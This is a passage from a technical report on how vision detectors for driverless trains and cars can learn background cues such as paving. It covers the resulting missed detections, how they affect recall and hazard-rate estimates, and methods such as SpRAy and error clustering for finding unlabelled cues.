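The correlated network's error rate was 0.09 points higher when the surroundings were random. The uncorrelated network's error rate also rose, by 0.05 points, even though its training data contained no link between sign and surroundings, so the uncorrelated test images are probably a little harder in themselves. Subtracting that rise leaves 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 points for the correlation, or about 20 of the 49,200 test images. These 0.04 points combine two effects of correlated training, which lowered the error rate by 0.01 points relative to uncorrelated training where the surroundings were the usual ones and raised it by 0.03 points where they were random.

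This is a rough estimate, because the standard deviations between runs reach 0.015 points and the published figures are rounded to 0.01. Some of it may not be due to the background. The panoramas also light the sign, and night scenes make up 19 percent of the urban panoramas but 6 percent of the natural ones. A dimly lit sign is therefore slightly more likely to be in an urban scene, and the network could detect the dim lighting from the sign's own pixels.

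The other networks showed a similar pattern. On correlated test images, correlated training gave better average accuracy in every comparison. The researchers report a p-value of 0.0001 for this advantage, but this overstates the evidence because half of the 54 pairs of results they tested come from the same training runs as the other half, with the network saved at a different point. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not in itself a sign of poor training, and that engineers should look for the reason behind it.

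That conclusion is sound, but the small error rates are a poor guide to how much harm background dependence can do elsewhere. Every network in the study was right more than 99 percent of the time, because the printed design of a sign is almost always enough to identify it, which left the background little chance to affect the answer. A distant person who covers a few dozen pixels gives a detector much less information, so the surroundings could have more influence. The surroundings could also be more informative. Knowing that a sign stands in a town still leaves dozens of possible classes, whereas in the invented railway data paving raises the share of people from 50 to 90 percent. Finally, these networks only had to name a sign that was already in the picture, so the study could not measure missed detections. It also left out rain, snow and fog, which the researchers want to add.

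### Explanations that pick up the background themselves

An attribution map can also mislead because the explanation method has itself learned a spurious cue. This can happen when engineers train a *concept embedding* to look for a concept inside a network. To find out whether a network represents foxes, for example, they feed it images in which somebody has marked the fox. At each position in the image, a chosen layer produces a list of numbers, h. A simple classifier learns a list of weights, v, so that the sum of the products, v · h, is high on the fox and low everywhere else. For a new image, the values of v · h form a map of where the network represents a fox. But if the foxes in the example images all stand in fields, v may partly respond to fields.

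In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this for more than 50 concepts in seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5 and DETR. They cut out the objects, pasted them onto other backgrounds and measured how well each concept map matched the object's true outline, using intersection over union (the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together). They trained some embeddings on all the example images at once and made others by averaging embeddings trained on single images.

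On road scenes, the score for street signs was 9.7 percent lower than on mixed backgrounds with the first method and 5.3 percent lower with the second. For cars, it was 6.8 and 2.5 percent lower. Schwalbe and colleagues stress the danger of missing wild animals on roads, but their figures for this are weaker, with scores 0.9 and 2.4 percent lower for the red fox and slightly higher for the wild boar. The score for the concept "person" was 2.3 percent lower with one method and 1.9 percent higher with the other, so an engineer's conclusion about people could depend on the method.

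A drop of this kind can come from the example images or from the network. To find out which, Schwalbe and colleagues retrained the embeddings on objects with random backgrounds. If the map improves, the example images caused the drop and the original map was an explanation error. If it doesn't, the network's representation may depend on the background. The new embeddings did clearly better on changed backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images, and one new background per image was enough. "Person" was among the concepts that improved most, which suggests that the example images had caused much of its drop.

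A drop that remains is harder to interpret. Pictures of machinery lowered the score for almost every concept, probably because objects are hard to separate from such a busy texture rather than because of a learned link. Some of the pasted backgrounds may also have contained the concept itself, such as a chair in a room. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found ever make a network fail. L-CRP, the method that gives each concept its own heatmap, avoids this particular error because it takes its concepts from the network's channels instead of training a classifier on example images.

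In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt all explanations that engineers compute after training. They call them "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality". Their example is a model that predicts from nine features whether a passenger will take an express or a local train. Some of the features are probably correlated, in which case SHAP's attributions are likely to misrepresent how the model decides. Images have the same problem, since neighbouring regions are nearly always correlated. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that, for now, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that people can understand by design, such as a linear regression or a decision tree.

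They are right that a safety argument should not rest on a heatmap alone, but their remedy of using transparent models is less convincing for cameras. Their practical example is a rule-based system for interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, and they name no transparent model that can find people in images. Transparency would not remove the dependence on background. A decision tree with the rule "paving means person" is easy to understand but would still fail when someone is standing on ballast, although an auditor would at least notice the rule. Changing the background of an image tests a neural network for this dependence without relying on any explanation.

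### Telling a fault from legitimate context

Whether a dependence is a fault cannot be read off a map or a pixel ratio. It depends on the answers to several questions about the model, its task and the place where it will run:

- Does the model's output change when the background changes and the object does not? If it doesn't, and the test covered the suspected cue, the map was probably wrong.
- Could somebody answer the question from the object alone? They could for "Is this a person?", but not for "Is this signal for my track?"
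- Why do the surroundings go with the answer, and will they do so throughout the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to run? A rule for placing signals may hold on a whole network, while a habit of recording people at level crossings says nothing about where trespassers will stand.
- Do the exceptions matter? Warnings of wildlife are rare in towns, but a car still has to recognise one there. A link can be real and still be unsafe to rely on if the rare cases are the dangerous ones.
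- Which way does the error go? Surroundings that raise the score of an empty patch of track may stop a train for nothing. If they lower the score of a real person, the train may not stop at all.
- Which part of the system should use the context? The module that judges danger needs to know that somebody is standing on a platform, but the detector should report that person with or without the platform.

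## How does background dependence make a train or car less reliable?

A detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold, so background dependence does harm only when a change of surroundings moves a score across that threshold. If the invented person detector has a threshold of 0.5, it still reports a nearby person who scores 0.6 on ballast instead of 0.9. Another person, farther away and in the rain, would score 0.7 on paving. If ballast also lowers that score by 0.3, to 0.4, the detector does not report them.

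The harm is therefore likely to fall on people who are already hard to see, where detectors have little room for further error. Bätz and colleagues grade the objects in RAIL-BENCH by size and by how much of each is hidden. Their best detector reached a mean average precision (a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes) of 39.6 at the easy level and 20.8 at the hard level.

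### Misses, false alarms and wrong classes

An unfamiliar setting made the detector miss the person in the rain, but a familiar setting can cause a false alarm. Suppose a post beside the track looks slightly like a person and scores 0.3 on ballast. At a level crossing the paving adds 0.3, so the score reaches 0.6 and the train brakes for the post. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals, along with recognising people and dangerous objects. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.35 the detector would find the person in the rain, but the train would also brake at crossings for shapes that look even less like people than the post does.

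The detector can also give an object the wrong label. The effect depends on how the rest of the system uses that label. The train will probably still brake if the detector labels a track worker as a bicycle, but if it labels the worker as an overhead-wire mast, a module that ignores fixed equipment will ignore the worker too. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on the German regional-train project, gives the perception system two objectives: to detect persons on the track, and to detect heavy obstacles, such as trees, rocks and cars, that could injure the passengers. A detector that mistook a person for a plastic bag would report neither a person nor a heavy obstacle.

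### Errors that last as long as the background

Background dependence can make a detector miss the same person in frame after frame, because someone standing on ballast in one frame is usually still standing on ballast in the next. Taking many pictures each second then corrects fewer misses than it would if the errors were independent. For example, if a detector misses 10 percent of people in any one frame and its errors are independent, it will miss a given person in five successive frames with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, it misses the same 10 percent of people in every frame, and the probability remains 1 in 10.

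Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. As the train approaches, the person fills more of the image, until at some distance the body alone is enough to raise the score above the threshold. Background dependence then delays detection instead of preventing it, and an engineer who checks only whether the system eventually detected each person won't notice the delay.

A second camera on the same train protects against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but it does little to prevent errors caused by the background if it feeds the same model, because both cameras show the model the same person on the same ballast. A lidar scanner is a better check on these errors because it measures shape and distance, not the colour or texture of paving, though a network trained on lidar data can also learn spurious cues.

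### Why a late detection costs a train more than a car

CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a summary of EU-funded research, points out that a train can avoid a collision only by stopping, so it has to detect an obstacle from farther away than its stopping distance. A car can also steer, and rubber tyres grip a road much better than steel wheels grip a rail. At speed v and constant deceleration a, the braking distance is

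d = v² / (2a).

The table uses invented but plausible decelerations and leaves out the reaction time.

| Speed | Car, 7 m/s² | Train, 0.8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 9 m | 77 m |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 236 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 482 m |

Suppose a detector normally picks up a person at 240 metres, which lets the train stop from 70 km/h with a few metres to spare. If the ballast delays detection until 150 metres, the train is still moving at 42 km/h when it reaches the person. The same delay makes no difference to a car at 70 km/h, which needs only 27 metres to stop. A car is more at risk at short range, such as when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles and the surroundings delay detection by a few frames.

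Human drivers face the same limit. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects earlier measurements of how far away drivers notice things on the track. In German field tests, drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day, 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket, and less than 60 metres at night with or without the jacket. The paper also cites an analysis of accidents in one European region, which estimates that drivers can avoid about 28 percent of collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent) and about 12 percent across all conditions.

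Current camera systems can have an even shorter range. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), a report on trials in the EU's rail research programme, describes a system that detected people at roughly 50 to 70 metres in a shunting yard, in daylight and good visibility. With the deceleration assumed above, a train could stop within that distance from about 32 to 38 km/h. Those speeds are enough for moving trains around a yard, but a train travelling that fast would have no spare stopping distance if a cue delayed detection further.

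### Overall recall depends on where people stand

Engineers usually summarise misses as recall, the share of real objects that the model detects. Split the people in a test set by background, and let background b contain N_b people, of whom the detector finds a share r_b. It then finds r_b · N_b people there. Adding up the backgrounds and dividing by the total number of people N gives

R = Σ_b r_b N_b / N = Σ_b w_b r_b, with w_b = N_b / N.

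Overall recall is thus a weighted mean of the recalls in the background groups, where each group's weight is the share of people who are in that group, not its share of track length. Even if a line runs over ballast for 99 percent of its length, the weight for ballast is the share of the people trains meet on the track who are standing on ballast.

The weights belong to the test set, and operation may have others. In this invented example the detector stays exactly the same:

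| Illustrative figures | Recall | Share of people in the test set | Share of people in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved crossing | 99.8% | 95% | 60% |
| Open ballast | 90% | 5% | 40% |
| **Missed overall** | | **0.69%** | **4.12%** |

In the test set, the model misses 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69% of people. In operation, it misses 0.60 × 0.2% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.12%, about six times the rate. People on ballast make up 5% of the test set but account for nearly three quarters of its misses. In a test with 1,000 people, though, that is only about 5 misses among 50 people on ballast, which is easy to put down to bad luck.

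Safe.trAIn set its target at a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, the chance that the detection function fails when there is something to detect. Zeller treats this as equal to 1 − recall. The invented detector comfortably meets the target on the test set, but in operation its probability of failure would be four times the target. It would miss the target if more than about 8 percent of the people on the track stood on ballast. According to Zeller's slides, the project evaluates recall on a set of scenarios, so the choice of scenarios determines how much each background counts toward the measured recall.

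A detector may have low recall on ballast because it has learned to rely on paving, or because people are harder to see against ballast. In tests included in Tagiew and Balaji's collection, drivers noticed flat rectangles of 0.4 m² from more than 750 metres away at 30 percent contrast, but from only 240 metres at 8 percent. The drivers had not learned a misleading association with the rectangles, so poor contrast can reduce detection without one. The cause doesn't change the danger to people on the track or the weighted mean, but it does affect the remedy. Training on more images of people on ballast may correct a learned dependence on paving, while poor contrast may require a better camera.

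### From missed people to hazards per hour

Railway engineers normally express safety requirements as hazards per hour, but the 1 percent target is not defined per unit of time. Zeller explains this choice by saying that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The figure comes from ATO-RISK, a German project on acceptable risk in automated rail operation, and from further analysis. In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband describes the project's method as semi-quantitative. He writes that an explicit risk analysis was probably necessary for many of the hazards because there were no established rules or comparable systems to refer to.

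Zeller states the aim behind the target as "overall as good as driver". According to the accident analysis, drivers prevent well under half of collisions, so the 99 percent refers to detecting people rather than stopping in time. A detector can have 99 percent recall at distances too short for any train to stop, so a recall figure is useful for safety only with the distance at which the engineers measured it.

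To convert the target into an hourly rate, one has to know the demand rate λ, or how often the train meets something that it has to detect:

hazard rate = λ × probability of failure on demand.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) make this calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board (GoA 4). They assume two demands on the detector every 24 hours, counting both obstacles and degraded camera data, such as from dense fog. A detector with a 1 percent failure probability would then produce 0.01 × 2/24 = 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ hazards per hour, or about one every 1,200 hours. At 4.12 percent, it would produce one about every 290 hours.

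Railway standards limit such rates through four safety integrity levels, level 4 being the strictest. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the rates for each level. The last two columns below come from dividing the failure probability by the upper limit.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazards per hour | Hours that must pass between demands, at 1% misses | The same, at 4.12% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
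| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | more than 1,000 | more than 4,120 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | more than 10,000 | more than 41,200 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | more than 100,000 | more than 412,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | more than 1 million | more than 4.1 million |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy and that this falls short of the tolerable rates. The conclusion is plausible for a busy line, but the two numbers can't be compared directly, because one is a share of cases and the other a rate over time. On a line where a train meets a person once in 2,000 hours, a detector that misses 1 percent stays within the limit for level 1. If its real failure probability is 4.12 percent because more of those people stand on ballast than the test assumed, it does not. (The rate is also only part of the requirement, since the standards prescribe development methods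 for each level as well.)

There isn't yet agreement on which level applies. Thomas and Conrad report that an earlier analysis set level 1 for selected automated driving functions, rising to level 3 in exceptional cases, and that the published analyses partly diverge. Gleirscher and colleagues adopt the level 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and try to meet it through redundancy. Each of their modules has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 percent of cases. That gives one module a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ hazards per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) Three independent modules,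 any one of which can stop the train, bring the rate to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Everything here rests on independence, and a shared background dependence undermines it. Suppose that each channel has the recalls of the invented detector, and that its misses are independent of the other channels' misses at crossings and also on ballast. Each channel then misses 4.12 percent of people in operation, so multiplication suggests that two channels together miss 0.17 percent. The correct figure is

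0.6 × 0.002² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.40 percent,

because the misses cluster on ballast. For all six channels in the three modules, multiplication gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ and the correct calculation gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, about 80 times as much. Six channels are still far better than one, and at two demands a day this design would remain within level 3. But the calculation is generous, as it assumes that nothing other than the background links the channels.

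Gleirscher and colleagues propose a check for such links. For every test image, an explanation method identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result, and a statistical test shows whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. This should expose two channels that both rely on the paving. It could pass a pair in which one channel relies on the paving and the other on the crossing barrier, although both lose the cue they rely on when somebody stands on open ballast. Comparing the channels' misses on each background would be more reliable. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the railway standard's rules on redundancy cover only random hardware faults, and that the systematic errors of a trained network have to be counted separately.

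### Measured effects in older and newer models

Two studies measured effects of this kind in trained models. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) found that models trained on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras recognised animals much less reliably at new places than at the places used in training. This is a realistic test for a train, which will also meet people at places missing from its training data, but a new place changes the light and camera angle as well as the background. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) isolated the effect of the surroundings better by editing selected objects out of pictures. It found that networks labelling street scenes relied heavily on cars to recognise the pavement beside the road. Streets without parked cars are common, and a vehicle that mistakes the pavement for road cannot tell where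 the pedestrian area begins.

Among the newer results, those of Bätz and colleagues are the most relevant to railways. They tested two detectors that had learned from everyday photos, and then trained them further on railway images. The further training raised the average precision for people from 45.4 to 58.7 for YOLO11L, and from 54.5 to 71.2 for the transformer DINO-DETR. Bätz and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference between ordinary datasets and railway surroundings. That difference includes the camera's viewpoint, the distances and the annotators' habits as well as the background, so the gain of 13 to 17 points doesn't measure the effect of background alone. It does show that a detector's performance on general photos is a poor guide to its performance from a driver's cab.

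Their results for plants are more telling, because they compare one kind of object in two places. The networks had to mark vegetation, and Bätz and colleagues scored them by intersection over union, first on whole images and then only between the rails. These are the scores for DeepLabV3+, which had learned from the street scenes of Cityscapes before any further training:

| Further training | Vegetation in the whole image | Vegetation between the rails |
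|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 20.0 |
| RailSem19, an older railway dataset | 84.7 | 16.7 |
| RAIL-BENCH | 90.0 | 60.3 |

A network trained on RailSem19 looks good overall but is close to useless on the track itself, where plants are most likely to obstruct a train. It scored 0.1 for low-growing plants between the rails, probably because the RailSem19 annotators preferred track labels for everything in the track bed, so the network had no examples of vegetation there. The two other networks that Bätz and colleagues tested show the same gap. Part of the gap must have another cause, since the network without any railway training scored only slightly better, and weeds between sleepers are presumably smaller and sparser than a hedge. The comparison covers only 65 images. Still, the shortfall shrank by more than 40 points once the training data showed plants in the track bed.

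The safe.trAIn project provides a more tentative example. It used TCAV, which uses concept embeddings to measure how relevant a concept is to one of the network's answers. For the answer "obstacle", the concepts of a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails received identical scores. Zeller interprets this as a sign that the answer depends on a context common to both, which is probably the rails. If so, the detector might react less to a person lying beside the track with a leg across the rail. But the example pictures for both concepts presumably contained rails, and Schwalbe and colleagues found that concept embeddings can pick up such backgrounds. The identical scores could therefore be an error in TCAV's explanation rather than a sign that the detector depends on the rails.

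### How few places the public rail datasets cover

To learn to find people on ballast, a detector needs photographs of people there, and these are difficult to take. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset made to provide them. Amateur actors stood, walked and lay on the tracks of a test centre in Görlitz, some in safety jackets and one in a kangaroo costume. For safety, the train always moved away from them. The researchers varied age, clothing, posture and group size, and left faces unblurred so that a network could not learn to detect people by the blur.

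That dealt with one spurious cue, but all the images come from one site on 24 April 2024, and none were taken at night. The 12,205 images are every fifteenth frame of about two hours of video recorded at 25 frames a second. Training a detector on these images alone would expose it to a great variety of people but very little variety in background.

Bätz and colleagues survey the public datasets recorded from a driver's point of view. Six of them, including their own, have labels for people:

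| Dataset | Size | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | staged, at one location |
| ESRORAD | about 100,000 images | urban, filmed from a car, few with tram tracks |
| MRSI | 2,983 images | urban and staged, very similar to one another |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps in 45 sequences | stations, urban, suburban and staged, none rural |
| OSDaR26 | 15,646 time steps | all of these, and rural |
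| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images | all of these, and rural |

The dataset sizes overstate the variety of backgrounds, because successive frames of a video show nearly the same one. The six datasets also overlap, since RAIL-BENCH includes images from both OSDaR collections. RailSem19 is more varied, with 8,500 images from 530 video sequences, but its annotators labelled only a few objects in each image. Manufacturers also have private recordings, but outsiders can't check what they cover. Even scene types like "rural" and "station" are too coarse to answer the question about the hypothetical detector, since both types contain paving and ballast.

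### What incidents can and cannot reveal

Laboratory results don't show whether a learned background cue has ever contributed to a crash. To find out, an investigator would need the recorded images and the exact version of the model, and would have to rerun the model with the background changed. A crash report that doesn't mention such a cue is therefore weak evidence that none was involved. Little evidence is available for railways. Tagiew and Balaji note that public records of human error in incidents and accidents are rare, and that operators don't like to publish them.

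It is also easy to mistake a rule that engineers wrote for a cue that a model learned. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the impact, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. That omission was a design decision, which investigators could find by examining the software's design, although its effect closely resembled the invented detector's trouble with people away from level crossings. The changing classifications could have had many causes, and the Board's finding does not link them to the background.

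The errors in the recent rail trials may also have causes other than background dependence. Most of the false alarms in the Europe's Rail tests came from people behind the safety line on a platform and from trains on the neighbouring track in curves. The system detected real people and trains, so it probably misjudged whether they were in the train's path. The remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes, where small size and overlapping bodies can be enough to explain them.

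## How can a cue that nobody labelled be found?

The engineers of the invented person detector have no record of the surface under each person, so they can't sort its misses by ballast and paving. To find an unlabelled cue, they can read explanations of individual detections or have a program search the whole test set for patterns. Both methods give them only a suspicion, which an experiment then has to confirm.

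### Do people notice a recurring background?

Safety assessors may soon have to judge a train's vision system partly by its explanations. TU Dresden's *New project* (2023) announced XRAISE, which studies this problem with funding from the German Federal Railway Authority from 2024 to 2026. As part of the project, Romy Müller and Wiebke Klausing ran the trespasser experiment in *When more precision is worse*. In each of 128 trials, their 59 participants saw a picture with the simulated AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", followed by five more pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI was presumably using the background if all five had the same background as the first picture, and ignoring it if only two or three did. The researchers varied the person's direction, action and distance from the track in the same way, and the participants rated the AI's work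 from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Mean rating, same in all five pictures | Mean rating, varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants looking for background dependence should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same. Instead, they gave slightly higher ones, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .100). For 40 participants the two ratings differed by less than five points, while 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred a varied one, so the average was not the result of two opposing groups cancelling out. When the distance varied, so that the AI seemed to ignore the most important feature, participants rated it significantly higher if the background stayed the same, even though this suggested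 that the AI was relying on the background instead.

An instruction video had warned the participants that pictures could be too similar and that this raised doubts about robustness. Müller and Klausing suspect that the participants judged whether the background matters to danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI was using it. In practice the pattern would be harder to spot, because the pictures might share only a rural setting or sunny weather.

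The participants were lay people, and a safety assessor who knows about spurious cues might do better. The pictures were static, and both the AI and its explanations were simulated. Participants may also have seen reliance on the background as harmless, because surroundings can be legitimate context for judging danger. The study is a good reason not to rely on untrained reviewers, but it doesn't show how often a professional would overlook the paving.

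In Müller's study of person detection, participants also tended to judge something other than the AI's task. They watched sequences in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. They knew that it could not assess danger, yet people's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor. It makes sense to prioritise position when assessing a whole train, but doing so makes it harder to find a pattern in a detector's errors. A reviewer who dismisses a miss because the person stood well clear of the track also discards evidence about whether the surface they stood on affected detection.

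A review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), gives a more favourable picture. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55 percent reported a benefit, 30 percent a disadvantage and 70 percent no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these. The evidence for a benefit was most consistent when people were looking for biases in a model, but the maps helped them more in recognising that a model relied on an artefact than in ruling this out. Interviews also showed that some AI developers stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. At least 62 percent of the studies used lay people, and only about 6 percent used AI experts.

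### When nobody knows what to look for

One study that the review counts among the benefits is less encouraging than the review suggests. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays and on photos of dogs after planting a cue in one class, either a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the class with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10 percent did.

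They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue and the others did not. These are the median answers:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
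| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. The review treats this as a benefit, whereas Adebayo and colleagues treat it as a failure because a 3 is not a rejection. Both readings fit the numbers, but a safety assessor needs a reason to stop an unsafe model, and a rating of 3 doesn't provide one. Only the participants who had a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV scores only concepts chosen in advance, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

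Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps directly. When a faulty model used a visible tag, its heatmaps highlighted the tag, but those of sound models often did too. The team scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photos, the simplest gradient maps scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a model was faulty. None of the heatmap methods worked reliably for the blurred background. That is the most worrying result for the railway example, because paving is more like a blur than a tag in that it changes the texture of a large area.

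Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this work in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether the information was missing from the explanations or whether people couldn't see it. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, using images of simple shapes. A separate network then learned to tell the two kinds of model apart from their explanations. On models it had not seen before, it was right for 80 percent of heatmaps when the cue was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise over the whole image, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contained traces of the cue. But the network had learned from models with the same cue it was tested on, and an engineer who could build such a training set would already know what to look for.

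### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

A program can also sort heatmaps by how much they resemble each other, without knowing the cue. This deals with another weakness of reading them one at a time: as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, individual maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids spurious cues. The standard method is spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It has four steps:

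1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically easier.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and cluster the maps by similarity.
4. Work out how many distinct clusters there are, and look at the images in the interesting ones.

For the third step, write each map as a list of numbers h. A common measure of the similarity between maps i and j is

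wᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² ),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88, and two maps at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. Let W be the table of all these values, D the diagonal table of its row sums, and L = D − W. If u assigns one number to each map, then

uᵀLu = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)².

This sum is zero only if maps with any similarity to each other have the same number. Suppose the maps form three groups with no similarity between them. Each group can then have its own number without raising the sum above zero, and L has exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the three eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump between the third and fourth smallest eigenvalues indicates three clusters. In a dataset with many classes, somebody still has to decide which classes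 to inspect first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore scores each class by how sharply its clusters separate, and uses the score to rank the classes by suspicion.

To apply SpRAy to the invented detector, the engineers would cut out each detected person with a margin of background, always placing the feet at the same spot. If the detector uses paving, many maps should show relevance below the feet at level crossings and little there on open ballast. The engineers could then see two clusters and compare the photos the maps came from. Because about 95 percent of the people stand on paving, they would need to treat the large cluster as the problem. The small, odd-looking cluster would contain the maps in which the detector relies on the body alone.

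But SpRAy can easily miss the paving. If every person in the test set stood on it, all the maps would show the same pattern and no second cluster would form. Relevance spread thinly over a large surface may disappear when the maps are shrunk, and differences in posture or distance may dominate the clustering. Errors in LRP's explanations also carry over to the clusters.

### Grouping the people the detector misses

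Engineers can start from the model's errors instead of using heatmaps. They take the *features* of each annotated person and the surrounding area, which are the numbers that a late layer of a network computes for that part of the image. They then group people with similar features and calculate recall for each group. If people on ballast have similar features, they may end up in the same group even though the annotations don't record ballast.

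In the invented test set of 1,000 people, the detector misses about 7, and 5 of these are among the 50 people on ballast. Suppose the grouping puts exactly those 50 people together. At the overall miss rate of 0.69 percent, a group of that size would have 5 or more misses only about once in 40,000 times. Even if the engineers examined 40 groups, the chance of seeing such a result in any of them would be about 1 in 1,000. They should still check the group on new images, especially if they adjusted the grouping after looking at the misses.

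The grouping could instead follow clothing, posture or distance. If the grouping spread the people on ballast evenly over ten groups, each would contain half a miss on average and none would stand out. The result also depends on the choice of network, because a network that barely encodes the surface can't separate people by it.

The engineers could also ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to describe the surface, nearby structures, shadows and anything else it can see around each person. They would then compare recall for every word that occurs often enough. This produces readable labels and may turn up cues that the engineers would not have thought of. But it misses any cue that the model doesn't mention, and small tagging errors can hide a large effect. Suppose the model correctly tags 80 percent of the people on ballast but also tags 5 percent of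 those on paving as standing on ballast. Because far more people are on paving, the "ballast" group then consists of 40 people who belong there and about 48 who don't, and its miss rate is 4.7 percent instead of 10 percent.

### Misses that poor visibility does not explain

Many misses have ordinary causes, such as distance or an obstructed view, and these can make it hard to find the misses caused by a learned cue. In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) set out to remove the ordinary misses. They used computer-generated street scenes, in which every pedestrian's exact position and outline are known. Hagn's dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which reprints the paper, gives the ten factors they used to describe each pedestrian: the position and size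 of the box (four numbers), distance, number of visible pixels, share hidden by other objects, and three measures of contrast with the background.

They trained a reference detector on generated scenes, ran it on other generated scenes and recorded which pedestrians it missed. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the ten factors alone whether a pedestrian was detectable. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 out of 1. Finally, they ran two detectors trained on real photos, one on the CityPersons dataset and the other on EuroCity Persons. From each detector's misses, they kept only the pedestrians that the classifier had classified as detectable, because visibility could not explain those misses.

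Hagn and Grau sorted the remaining misses by the 3D figure involved. Of about 150 human figures, 23 stood out among the misses for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity detector. One was a man in traditional Arab clothing, and several were children sitting or kneeling. Both datasets come from European streets, where such figures are probably rare. Some findings had simpler causes. The CityPersons detector was counted as missing a woman with a luggage trolley because the correct box included the trolley and the detector's box did not.

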